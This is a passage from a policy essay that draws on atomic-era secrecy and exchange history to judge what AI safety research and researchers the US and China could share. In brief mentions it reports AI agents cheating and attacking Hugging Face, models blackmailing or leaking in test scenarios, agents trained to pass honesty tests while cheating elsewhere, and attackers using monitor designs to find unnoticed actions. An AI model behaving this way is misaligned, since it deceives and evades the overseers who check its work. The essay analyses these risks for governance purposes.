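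China could keep using a delivered chip after breaking its promise. Renting China chips in an American-controlled data centre would instead provide the benefit over time, and the owner could stop it by switching off access.

Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader instead share some of its technology in return for a promise not to pursue a more dangerous kind. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. The shared technology helps the competitor stay close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the bargain. But when the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. American officials might also see little appeal in an arrangement that works by keeping China close behind.

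The United States could instead use chips as a threat. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get an agreement that binds both countries. Washington hasn't clearly chosen between bargaining and strict control. Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), expects a policy in between.

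Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants to keep safety talks entirely separate from economic competition. She reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that such talks could be another attempt to contain China. Her advice seems right for routine safety information. If accident reports depended on chip sales, every trade dispute would give one side a reason to stop reporting, even though both would still benefit from the reports. A much larger concession, such as a limit on development that both countries could check, might require more in return.

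Chinese minerals may be the closest match to uranium. The United States needs them, and Stan notes that a deadline for a minerals deal was approaching in November 2026. China could offer minerals in return for AI research, as Britain offered ore for atomic information. American officials would probably want to limit any such trade to subjects that did little for China's capabilities.

### Why item-by-item balance may fail

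Governments that distrust each other may want to trade secrets of equal value, but they would have trouble agreeing on what each secret is worth. Britain and the United States would have had this trouble if they had tried to trade secret for secret in 1940. A safety result can also look unimportant until an accident shows why it mattered.

Counting items would be easier but could encourage the wrong behaviour. If each country had to supply one incident report for every report it received, a country with few serious accidents would soon fall behind and might file trivial reports to catch up. A country with many might withhold some until the other had matched those it had already sent.

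The steel firms avoided this problem by making many small trades that they expected to roughly even out over time. Von Hippel found that companies in the oil and chemical industries used formal licences when a single piece of know-how was very valuable. AI rivals could combine the two approaches by exchanging routine safety information freely and negotiating separately over anything that might change which of them leads.

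They could also agree to equal duties instead of trading item for item. If both promised to report every incident above an agreed level of severity, both would be keeping that promise even in a year when one reported ten incidents and the other two. The country reporting ten would give more information, but it would also have had more incidents that the other needed to hear about.

Each country would still need a way to notice if the other was hiding something. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can conceal its progress for longer has more to gain from breaking an agreement, because it builds a larger lead before its rival responds. Slow detection would weaken an agreement to report incidents in a similar way. An accident with outside victims, like the attack on Hugging Face, is hard to hide for long, so a government that failed to report it would risk losing the other side's reports.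 A failure that stayed inside a laboratory, however, might remain secret for years.

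## Can safety research be shared without passing on capabilities?

A government can exchange information with a rival more safely by leaving out whatever would make the rival stronger. To do this it needs a secrecy carve-out, a rule that keeps named information out of an exchange or lets only named information in. American officials used five kinds of carve-out between 1942 and 1962, some by agreement with Britain. None separated harmless from dangerous information perfectly, and they failed in different ways.

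### Five ways to draw the line

| How officials drew the line | Example | What it let through | What it blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| By present use | American atomic policy, December 1942 | Methods Britain was already developing, such as gaseous diffusion | Plutonium plant designs and all work on the bomb itself |
| By section of work | Quebec Agreement, 1943 | Research results between people working on the same part of the project | Results in parts where Britain had no researchers, and most data on large plants |
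| Positive list | *Modus vivendi*, 1948 | Nine named subjects, including radiation safety | Weapons, and anything nobody had thought to name |
| Negative list | Policy on other military secrets, 1950 | Almost everything, including new inventions | A limited number of closed fields |
| Concept without design | Coded locks for nuclear weapons, 1962 | The idea of the lock | The circuits, and the warhead around them |

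The present-use rule favoured the country that was ahead, but a version of it could suit AI safety. If American researchers found a flaw in a kind of model that Chinese companies already ran, they could share the fix without discussing more advanced models. This would make China's current systems safer while teaching its developers little about how to build the next ones.

Limiting an exchange to certain areas of work fails when people cannot keep those areas separate. British scientists at Los Alamos learned a good deal about plutonium that the rules were meant to keep from them. AI companies would have the same difficulty, because training a model to behave well and training it to perform well often involve the same tools and people.

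Rivals would be wise to use a positive list of what may be shared rather than a negative list of what may not, since an oversight would then delay an exchange instead of revealing a secret. A negative list would also show the other side which fields a country considers most valuable.

Rivals could avoid disputes like the one over plutonium metallurgy in 1948 if their sharing agreements listed specific finished items, such as a particular form or piece of software, instead of broad subjects.

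Sharing only a concept works when the concept is harmless and the recipient can work out the rest. But sometimes the concept is most of the secret. *Declassifying Classified Information*, a chapter on American secrecy rules, counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first major release of atomic information, because it showed every other country that a bomb would work. In a smaller example from AI, Bucknall and colleagues note that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Anyone who heard that phrase could use the method immediately.

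### How three countries agreed on what to publish

These rules governed what one government could tell another in private. The United States, Britain and Canada also had to decide what to make public. They held many of the same wartime secrets, so if one country published a shared secret, the other two could no longer protect it.

The Americans published a general account of the bomb project, the Smyth Report, five days after Hiroshima. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote it, and James Chadwick approved its release for Britain. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, gives the rules that Smyth drew up with Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to General Groves. Information had to pass three tests:

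- It helped people understand the project, or it was likely to be truly useful to American scientists.
- Competent scientists already knew it, or could guess it now that they knew the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs, or 15 competent scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year.

The college laboratory test suits AI because it judges a secret by how long a rival would need to discover it alone. Officials would have to keep repeating the test, however, because the answer would change quickly.

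In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman for a lasting policy on secrecy. Tolman's committee of seven scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that hiding science could make the United States safer in the long run. They saw good reasons for secrecy if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought secrecy would badly weaken the country in twenty years.

The committee sorted atomic information into three classes. Officials could release basic science at once if it had little direct use in making bombs. They should withhold knowledge that was valuable both in peacetime and for weapons for a period that depended on how likely war seemed. Facts of immediate military use, such as the size of the bomb stockpile, should stay secret until the threat of atomic war had fallen.

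Groves's staff turned this into a guide, dated 30 March 1946. Each document went first to the director of the organisation responsible for it, then to an expert reviewer, and finally to a declassification officer, who made the decision. At first the Army blocked anything the guide did not specifically release. Scientists objected, and the Army agreed to leave the details to the reviewers' judgement. In 1947 about 120 reviewers recommended releasing more than 1,000 of some 1,200 documents.

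Britain and Canada adopted the American guide. In February 1947 the Combined Policy Committee approved a British proposal on declassification procedure, according to minutes from the Office of the Historian. Joint declassification went ahead despite the 1946 ban on exchanging industrial information, because the same law let the Atomic Energy Commission release data whose publication would not harm American security. British scientists could then read the published data.

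Delegates from the three countries first met in November 1947, and the Americans issued a revised guide the following March. The delegates then met roughly once a year. The fourth meeting was due to open at Harwell, the British atomic research station, on 9 February 1950. *Talks on Atom Secrets*, a newspaper report from that week, says no rule would change until the three governments had heard about it.

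Klaus Fuchs had come to the 1947 conference from Britain, and police arrested him a week before the Harwell meeting. His arrest ended the talks on a fuller atomic partnership, but the declassification meetings continued, and the sixth took place in April 1953. They probably continued because their purpose was to decide what everyone, including the Soviet Union, could read.

Revisions to the guide gradually declassified more information. Time reported that one revision let anyone learn how to build a low-power reactor but kept large plutonium-producing reactors and weapons secret. Physics Today's *Low Power Reactors* (1952) announced another revision that April. When no firm rule covered a piece of information, the Commission asked whether releasing it would help the American programme more than a potential enemy's. AI rivals would need a different test, because they would share safety research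 partly to help each other. They could ask whether a release would reduce the danger from the rival's systems more than it would increase the rival's strength.

Rivals could not easily copy the meetings, because delegates would reveal a lot about their secrets by discussing what to keep secret. Even within the United States, Tolman's committee wanted each reviewer to see only part of the guide because the full guide revealed too much about the project. The United States and China could instead agree publicly on criteria for what to keep secret, and each could apply them to its own research.

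Either government might then abuse the criteria. Quist reports that Commission officials apparently acted improperly in 1947 and 1948 when they kept secret the records of wartime radiation experiments on people, partly to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. An AI company could similarly call an embarrassing accident too sensitive to report.

### Four risks in four areas

Bucknall and colleagues sort AI safety research by what could go wrong if rivals worked on it together, whereas the atomic guides sorted information by subject. Their first concern is that the work might advance the most capable AI everywhere. It might also help the rival more than the country sharing it, expose other national secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

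They assess four areas for these risks. Verification research develops methods that let one party check another's claims about its AI systems or computing hardware. Protocols are agreed procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. The other two areas are evaluations and infrastructure, meaning shared computers and software for safety research.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Enables sabotage |
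|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Unlikely if it only checks existing claims | Unlikely if both sides already know what they are checking | Possible, because inspectors may see chips and security systems | Possible, through a backdoor that fakes compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Very little | Unlikely unless they are very detailed | Little, though countries may bend standards in their own favour |
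| Infrastructure | Possible, because the tools have many uses | Less likely, because both sides have the tools | Possible if it builds on national systems | Possible, through misuse or tampering |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly | Possible, through methods that draw out a model's best performance | Depends on the subject | Low for shared questions, higher for joint testing |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research and protocols to be the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. Confirming how much computing power a company used checks a figure the company has already stated, and does not improve anyone's model. Protocols mostly record what all the parties already know. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could still cooperate on infrastructure and evaluations if they chose the projects carefully.

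Verification research seems riskier than this ranking suggests, because two of its four risks are real. One proposal is to develop the tools in the open and pay outsiders to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide. Joint work has an advantage here that it lacks elsewhere, because a country is more likely to trust a checking method that its own engineers helped build.

Bucknall and colleagues based their ratings on informed judgement rather than experiments, and they left the benefits of cooperation for others to study. Their areas are so broad that the risk of sharing depends on the example. Joint standards for protecting model weights count as a protocol but could reveal weaknesses in existing security, while a test for biased answers is an evaluation that gives away almost nothing. They do not rate methods of training models to behave well, which are often the hardest to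 separate from capability.

### Do safety scores rise with capability?

Researchers have measured a related question, which is whether more capable models also score better on safety tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave several dozen language models a set of ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined the results into one capability score for each model, then compared the ranking by capability with the ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. For their chat models they found:

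| What a high safety score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognises everyday ethical norms | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Gives answers that people prefer in conversation | 0.79 |
| Knows how likely its answers are to be right | 0.20 |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people (prompts that try to get round its refusals) | −0.31 |
| Does not simply agree with the user | −0.67 |
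| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the safety tests at the top of the table were hardly distinct from them. Ren and colleagues put around half of the safety tests in this group. They warn that a company could build a more powerful model and present its higher scores as progress on safety.

Later work shows how much the answer depends on the test. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models use dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on two knowledge exams with their behaviour. Models with higher scores tended to be better at completing retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios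 (−0.44 across 21 models). The negative correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers added newer models, bringing the total to 40.

A government that received only a rival's safety test scores could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Small samples can mislead, as Wang and colleagues found when they compared two safety tests. They at first saw a strong trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. They also found a flaw in the scoring of a test in which models have to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what AI systems did. A model that always answers "unsafe" scores 2*π*/(1 + *π*), where *π* is the share of records that are unsafe. That share was 0.527, so this useless strategy scored 0.69, higher than five real models.

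None of these studies directly measured a capability externality, meaning whether a particular safety method also makes a model stronger. They compared different models, which shows only whether stronger models tend to get better safety scores. A test's correlation with capability also doesn't show how much its questions would help a rival. The ethics test had a high correlation, but a rival would gain very little from its questions, while the weapons test had a strongly negative correlation and its questions could still help someone who wanted to build a dangerous model.

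A better experiment would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the safety method and one without, and test both for safety and capability. A government could do this before deciding whether to share the method. The result might not hold for a much larger model, but it would be better evidence than a title that describes the work as safety research.

### Sorting six items

The four risks are easier to apply to a particular item than to a whole area. These ratings are estimates, and details of the design could change most of them:

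| Item | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Enables sabotage | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-report format | Low | Low | Low | Low | Publish it |
| Method for attesting training compute | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Develop it in the open |
| Test for cheating by agents | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Share the test but not the scores |
| Design for monitoring agents | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Share the idea but not the working details |
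| Preference-training recipe | High | High | Medium | Low | Keep it, unless it is already public |
| Biological-weapons test questions | Low | Medium | High | High | Keep them |

The countries could share a blank incident-report form without revealing secrets, but a completed report might reveal some if it describes a security flaw that nobody has repaired. They would need to agree on when they can delay a report and which details they can omit.

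A method for attesting training compute would let a developer prove that it had kept the amount of calculation used to train a model below an agreed limit. Bucknall and colleagues think this research is unlikely to improve anyone's models. The danger is that engineers may need to know a lot about a rival's chips to build a reliable compute meter, although some proposed devices would work without those details.

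**Test for cheating by agents.** An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. It cheats if it gets a good result by breaking the rules, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face. A rival could use the test to make its agents more honest, which would also make them more useful. It could also train them to pass the test while they cheated elsewhere. Each country should therefore keep some of the test's tasks secret, both to catch such training and to keep the answers out of training data.

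**Design for monitoring agents.** A monitor watches what an agent does and raises an alarm or stops it. An attacker could use the full design to learn which actions go unnoticed, and a country that installed a rival's monitor would have to worry about a backdoor. The general idea is much safer to share, and so are methods for testing monitors, which Bucknall and colleagues think avoid some of the risks of testing the models themselves. Scientists could also warn each other off a bad approach without explaining why, as American and Russian weapon designers did.

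A preference-training recipe is a detailed method for training a model on people's judgements of its answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Such training makes models more useful as well as safer, so a new and better recipe would be one of the worst things to give a rival. The same steps may produce both improvements, in which case the part that improves performance could not be left out.

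Questions that test an AI model's knowledge of biological weapons can contain dangerous knowledge themselves, and a weapons programme could use a set of them to measure its model's progress. Each country could write its own questions and tell the other only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold. Early experiments with secure test environments suggest that one party may also be able to test another's model without revealing the questions.

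### Should rivals avoid technical subjects altogether?

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that the United States may be safer if it avoids technical cooperation with China. This commentary from an American research organisation accepts that dangerous Chinese AI could harm Americans, but argues that too much safety technology can also be used for other purposes. Preference training can make a model follow Communist Party ideology as easily as liberal values. A test of a model's hacking ability can help someone train a model that hacks better.

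Even basic research can pass on capabilities. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, often to judge whether it is safe. According to RAND, their discoveries have in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These designs were no safer but needed less computing power, which is especially useful to Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips. Nobody could have removed the capability before sharing such a discovery, because nobody yet knew it would lead to a more efficient design.

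RAND also worries about risk compensation, because making AI safer might encourage China to put it into its armed forces while it is still unreliable. It prefers talks on risk management, incident reporting and the thresholds at which a model becomes too dangerous. The United States could also learn from these talks, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

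One reply is that China's researchers will soon discover most of the same methods themselves. RAND accepts that this is partly true but says that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. That is a good reason to keep a new preference-training recipe secret, but not to withhold a method for attesting training compute, which gives nobody a lead in building models.

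The line between technical and nontechnical subjects is therefore too crude. Some technical work is nearly harmless to share, and some policy discussions are more sensitive than they look. An official who argues hard over a particular danger threshold, for example, may reveal that his country's models are close to it. RAND also wants American and Chinese experts to get to know each other now so that they can cooperate later, but they would struggle to learn whether they can work together on technical problems without discussing any.

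RAND's objection is strongest against open-ended joint research, where neither side knows what it will find. A finished item is easier to judge because each government can have its own experts examine it before deciding whether to share it.

### Where the atomic comparison fails

Hatz's review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, partly because the differences show which old solutions will not work for AI. Three differences matter most for exceptions to secrecy.

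The American government controlled almost all atomic research in the 1940s, so its officials could usually deliver what they agreed to share. Today, companies do most of the leading AI research. An American diplomat could promise China a safety method that OpenAI or Anthropic then refused to hand over. Each company also has commercial rivals at home, which might learn the method too. An agreement between governments would therefore need the companies' consent or a law compelling them to share.

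**Open publication.** Atomic information stayed secret until officials released it, but AI researchers often publish before officials are involved. Excluding a method from a sharing agreement does not protect it if anyone can download it, and two governments could waste months negotiating such an exclusion. Publication can also make negotiation unnecessary, because it gives a company's safety method to every rival. This works well for incident-reporting formats and honesty tests, but it also gives the method to criminals, who would not be party to any agreement.

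Tighter secrecy might not last. Hatz describes a study by Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concluded that even an AI laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos would leak its main ideas, and that its rivals would stay close behind.

Even with scientists from Los Alamos, Britain needed more than five years to make a bomb, because it had to build reactors and chemical plants first. If an American official had told the British too much in 1948, the mistake would have taken years to affect anyone's weapons. But someone who copies an AI model's weights can run the model the same day with enough computers. Nuclear history has no close parallel to this, and a later agreement could not undo the copying.

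Chips are the part of AI that most resembles uranium and reactors. They are physical, expensive and difficult to make, so inspectors could in principle count them. Hatz cites a study in which Mauricio Baker argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could be about as manageable as with a nuclear one if inspectors concentrated on the hardware. But chips are not radioactive, so a hidden data centre is harder to detect than hidden uranium.

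## What do exchanged researchers carry home?

An exchange agreement can exclude secret documents and software, but it is much harder to control what a visiting researcher learns. Part of what they learn is tacit knowledge, unwritten know-how that people pass on mainly by working together. British scientists brought a good deal of it home from Los Alamos after the war, and the United States could not take it back by law. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, had also been giving American secrets to the Soviet Union.

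### Why a written description may not be enough

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) examines seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had first run one in 1968 and kept it secret for two years. The laser needed an even electrical discharge through gas at atmospheric pressure, where electricity tends to jump across in an arc. Nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, even with internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken in somebody who knew how to build one.

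In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what the articles left out. The wire between the laser's top electrode and a large capacitor, which stores electric charge, had to be short. Someone with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the longer wire would stop the laser from working. Anyone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

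The successful laboratories could not simply have written better instructions, because they did not fully understand the laser themselves. One laboratory had supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and given the impression that they had to be cut very precisely. A British laboratory found this too difficult, but another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group had built one with aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that the laboratory that struggled could have saved six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours.

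The university laboratories also competed with one another, so they were less open than they appeared. They let visitors in and answered their questions but volunteered nothing. One scientist said he told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". This kept secrets effectively because visitors could not ask about a detail without knowing it mattered. The most helpful British laboratory was a government one, which was so far ahead that the universities could not threaten its reputation.

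An AI company trying to hide its training methods from a visitor would have a similar problem in reverse. If its staff did not know which details made a method work, they could not be sure they had hidden those details.

### Can a country copy a bomb from a drawing?

In a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, he and Graham Spinardi argue that tacit knowledge is also important in designing nuclear weapons. American designers told them that a new colleague with the right physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By the late 1980s the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they thought a prediction of a bomb's power was "pretty good" if it came within 25 per cent of the test result. They relied on experience to judge when to trust the programs. One designer had tried and failed to put this knowledge into a secret textbook.

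These designers had a reason to stress experience, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and argued that they needed tests to keep their skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore also looked at how long each country took to build its first bomb:

| Country | Start of work | First test | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | Some British scientists, but no earlier bomb to copy |
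| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed diagram and description from Fuchs |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known design to copy |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Some data that departing Soviet experts left behind |

The Soviet Union took slightly longer to copy the American plutonium bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, first asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He later said the information from Fuchs had not substantially reduced the number of experiments. He had good reason to emphasise his own team's work, but the Soviet engineers certainly had trouble making the explosives and the electrical system. Still, Fuchs's material let them pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had.

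The dates are weak evidence about tacit knowledge alone, because every weapons programme except the later American laboratory at Livermore had to make its own plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a bomb, and some had far more money than others. The first tests by later countries also seem to have worked, which is surprising if designers badly needed personal contact with an earlier programme. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that tacit knowledge may matter less for moving from atomic to hydrogen bombs, since three of the four countries that followed the United States did so faster.

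Livermore is a useful comparison because it had enough money and fissile material. The laboratory opened in 1952, and its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. But the two laboratories got on badly, and few of Livermore's scientists had designed a weapon before. Livermore's first two bombs fizzled, and the first was too weak to destroy its test tower. However, Livermore had chosen an unusual design, so working more closely with Los Alamos might not have prevented these failures.

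### The British mission to Los Alamos

James Chadwick, who led the British scientists in the United States, decided in 1943 that Britain should drop any plan for its own wartime bomb and help the Americans build theirs. *The British Mission* (Fakley) names 19 scientists in the team at Los Alamos. Visitors and consultants brought the number to about 30 at most, according to *Crucial?* (Lee, 2022). Several were refugees from continental Europe, including Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, whose calculations had started the British project.

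Groves first wanted the British to work as a separate group under Chadwick, who would assign their tasks. The laboratory soon dropped this plan and placed them in its existing groups. Most worked on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. Frisch led the group that first demonstrated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needed, and Egon Bretscher led experiments for a possible hydrogen bomb. Nearly a third of the long-term British members headed groups.

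The Americans did not let the British join the groups that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy, and they kept almost all of them out of the plutonium plant at Hanford. Electromagnetic separation of uranium was much more open. About 35 British scientists worked on it at Berkeley, California, with complete access there and at the plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Their leader, Mark Oliphant, ran the Berkeley laboratory when its director was away.

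The British also brought know-how to Los Alamos. The physicists there understood atomic nuclei well but knew much less about how solids and liquids move under an explosion. Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on the subject, gave them simple ways to think about implosion that they had missed in their mathematics. Chadwick told London that "anything short of kidnapping would be justified" to get Taylor there. James Tuck suggested the shaped explosives that made the implosion even.

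Groves thanked the British warmly but maintained that the Americans could have managed without them. Lee agrees that the United States would probably have built the bomb anyway, although she thinks the British did far more than you would expect from their numbers. Both countries gained from having them there, which is one reason the arrangement lasted until the end of the war.

### What the 1946 Act could not take back

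The Atomic Energy Act forced British government employees to leave Los Alamos. According to *Los Alamos and the British Mission* (Piccolo, 2023), British scientists could no longer read even the reports they had written. Ernest Titterton, an electronics expert, had special permission to stay and was the last to leave, in April 1947. Carson Mark, a Canadian government employee, was allowed to stay and became head of the laboratory's theoretical division that year.

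Britain gave William Penney the job of designing its bomb. He had calculated the best height for the American bombs to explode and had watched the attack on Nagasaki from an observation aircraft. He and other former members of the mission had left their papers behind, so they wrote a manual from memory. Fuchs was especially helpful. His memory was excellent because of his work for the Soviet Union, and he was the only one who had taken documents away.

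The team could list the parts of the American bomb and explain how it worked, but it knew least about the areas the Americans had closed to it. Some members had picked up tricks for handling plutonium, but nobody knew how to make containers for melting it safely, and Britain had to learn the chemistry of polonium, another radioactive metal in the bomb, almost from the beginning. The British also had to repeat experiments because they had left the exact results in America.

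The British had meant to copy the Nagasaki bomb exactly but could not, partly for safety reasons. The Americans had put the bomb together on the ground, but the British thought it too dangerous for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon. They wanted the crew to finish the assembly in the air, then worried that a chain reaction might begin during this work. Penney changed the design in September 1950, and the team changed it again the following year. The new version needed more precise explosives than Britain could make, so the engineers filled small gaps with adhesive tape.

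It is hard to say how much time the mission saved. Britain took about as long as France, which had no known design to copy and nobody who had worked on bomb design at Los Alamos. But Britain had to wait for plutonium however much Penney's team knew. The two Windscale reactors started only in October 1950 and June 1951, and they barely produced enough for a test in October 1952. The team was still solving problems that summer, so the test would probably have been late without any knowledge from Los Alamos.

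The mission probably helped Britain more by giving it people who knew what a working bomb looked like and which problems had solutions. Fakley writes that when the two countries compared their weapons in 1958, their separate work since the war was "remarkably similar". This happened even though the Americans had kept their files closed for more than a decade.

Lee describes newer work by historians who see the 1946 Act as less of a break with wartime policy than earlier historians did. The mission's experience supports this view, since the Americans had kept the British away from plutonium since 1943.

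### Klaus Fuchs and Donald Maclean

Fuchs had been a communist student in Germany and fled to Britain in 1933. The British security service, MI5, had reports of his politics but no proof that he was still active. In 1941 it cleared him for atomic research because the project needed him. He offered his services to Soviet intelligence that year. When he went to the United States at the end of 1943, the Americans relied on British assurances that the mission's members were trustworthy.

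Fuchs worked first in New York on gaseous diffusion and then, from August 1944, at Los Alamos on implosion, so he knew about both making bomb material and designing the bomb. Groves had divided the project so that most people knew only their own part, but Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, brought Fuchs into discussions of the whole problem, according to the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*. In a single meeting with a Soviet agent, Fuchs handed over what he knew about building an atomic bomb, including how to detonate it. He also passed on the discovery that plutonium fissions spontaneously at a high rate, which had forced Los Alamos to abandon its first plutonium design.

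Fuchs stayed at the laboratory until June 1946 because its new director wanted to keep him. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) reports that he attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb that April. The design discussed there proved unworkable, and the Americans found the one that worked only in 1951, when Fuchs was already in prison, so he could not have given it to the Soviet Union.

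MI5 checked Fuchs again after the war, when he became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, and found nothing. The Americans uncovered him in 1949 by decoding old Soviet messages. He confessed in January 1950, and his arrest a few days later ended the talks on a fuller atomic partnership. The vetting had failed because MI5 looked for signs of disloyalty in a man who worked hard and behaved quietly, and whose colleagues admired him.

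The Nuclear Museum lists Maclean and Fuchs among the Soviet spies who had infiltrated the British project while it was ahead of the American one. Maclean came to the British embassy in Washington in 1944 and became the British joint secretary of the Combined Policy Committee in early 1947. He could read the committee's papers on uranium supplies and on what each government wanted from the others, though the committee did not discuss bomb design. Soviet analysts could have used figures for the ore to estimate how many bombs the United States could make. Maclean also had a pass to enter the American Atomic Energy Commission's headquarters unescorted.

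An exchange therefore has to protect the officials who run it as well as the scientists who take part. For example, American and Chinese officials who kept a list of safety subjects too sensitive to share would be a good target for another country's spies.

### Two different dangers

The risk that a partner learns too much and the risk that secrets leak to a third country need different precautions. British scientists who picked up techniques for handling plutonium were doing what curious people in a laboratory normally do, and Britain remained an ally. The Americans could reduce this risk by keeping them out of certain laboratories. Fuchs broke his promises and passed secrets to the Soviet Union, which neither government had agreed to. Closing the plutonium laboratory did not stop him, because he was a trusted expert in another part of the project.

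Limiting the number of visitors reduces the risk of a leak. If each visitor has a 1 per cent chance of passing secrets to a third country, the chance that at least one does so is about 17 per cent with 19 visitors (1 − 0.99¹⁹) and about 5 per cent with five. These figures are invented. One well-informed visitor such as Fuchs can do more harm than many who see little, so what each visitor can see matters at least as much as how many there are.

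Vetting is much less useful between rivals. British vetting could have caught Fuchs because he was secretly working for another country. A Chinese researcher visiting an American laboratory might report everything he saw to his own government without deceiving anyone, since both sides would expect him to. He could also leak to a third country, but that would worry most American officials less.

### Can AI researchers move between countries?

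Even close allies have found it easier to promise exchanges of AI staff than to carry them out. In April 2024 the American and British governments agreed that their AI safety institutes would jointly test at least one public model and explore staff exchanges. The institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI together later that year. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

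In September 2025 the governments promised again to exchange talent between the two institutes, this time as part of a wider technology deal. That December the United States suspended work on the deal over trade disagreements. The second promise suggests that few people had moved under the first, although the governments may have wanted to continue something that was working. The institutes' published results come mostly from joint testing, which each team could do from its own country.

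Rivals face legal barriers as well. American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to permanent residents or to published information, and much safety research is not on the control lists. A Chinese visitor could therefore discuss a published test freely, but an American company might need a licence before letting him work on its unpublished software, and a cautious company would probably not let him visit.

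China has its own restrictions. In 2020 it began requiring companies to get permission before exporting some AI technologies, including personalised recommendation algorithms. The rules cover transfers through technical cooperation as well as sales. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travellers would reveal secrets or that the Americans might detain them to gain leverage. Those who travelled anyway were to report their plans first and describe their meetings afterwards.

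Both governments already treat a researcher's knowledge as something that can cross a border. Their rules are reasonable because people remember what they see, but the rules also make it hard for researchers to pass on the know-how that would make a shared safety method work.

### Four ways to bring researchers together

A secondment is only one option, and probably the least suitable one for rivals. The ratings below are estimates based on the historical cases:

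| Arrangement | Safety knowledge it would carry | Capability it might carry |
|---|---|---|
| Secondment into a laboratory | The most, including how staff notice and judge failures in their newest models | The most, including training methods and which ideas have failed |
| Joint work on older open models | Practical skill in testing and monitoring, but little about new kinds of failure | Little about the newest models, though some general research skill |
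| Neutral site in a third country | As much as each side chooses to bring | Less than a secondment, because visitors never see a rival's laboratory |
| Short technical workshops | Particular warnings and results, with little tacit knowledge | The least, if each side checks its papers first |

A visitor inside an AI laboratory would learn a great deal without opening a secret file. He could see which teams were growing, how many chips an experiment used and which projects the company had dropped. Knowing that a competitor has tried an idea and given it up can save months of work. Even if the company confined him to a safety team, he would still talk with people from other teams at lunch, much as the British did at Los Alamos.

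Joint work on older open models avoids most of this. Anyone can already download the weights, so neither side reveals a model by using it, and both can run the same test on the same system. The researchers would learn how the other team sets up experiments and decides whether an odd result matters. The main disadvantage is that an older model may not show the failures that worry people most, such as recognising when somebody is testing it. The researchers might also pick up efficient methods they could use on newer models at home.

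A neutral site in, for instance, Singapore would let people work together for months without entering each other's laboratories. It could also make travel easier for Chinese researchers who are reluctant to visit the United States. Export rules would still apply, because an American who explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in Singapore is exporting it. The host country would learn much of what the visitors brought, so both governments would have to trust it. A neutral site is most useful for work that takes longer than a conference, and researchers there could use open models.

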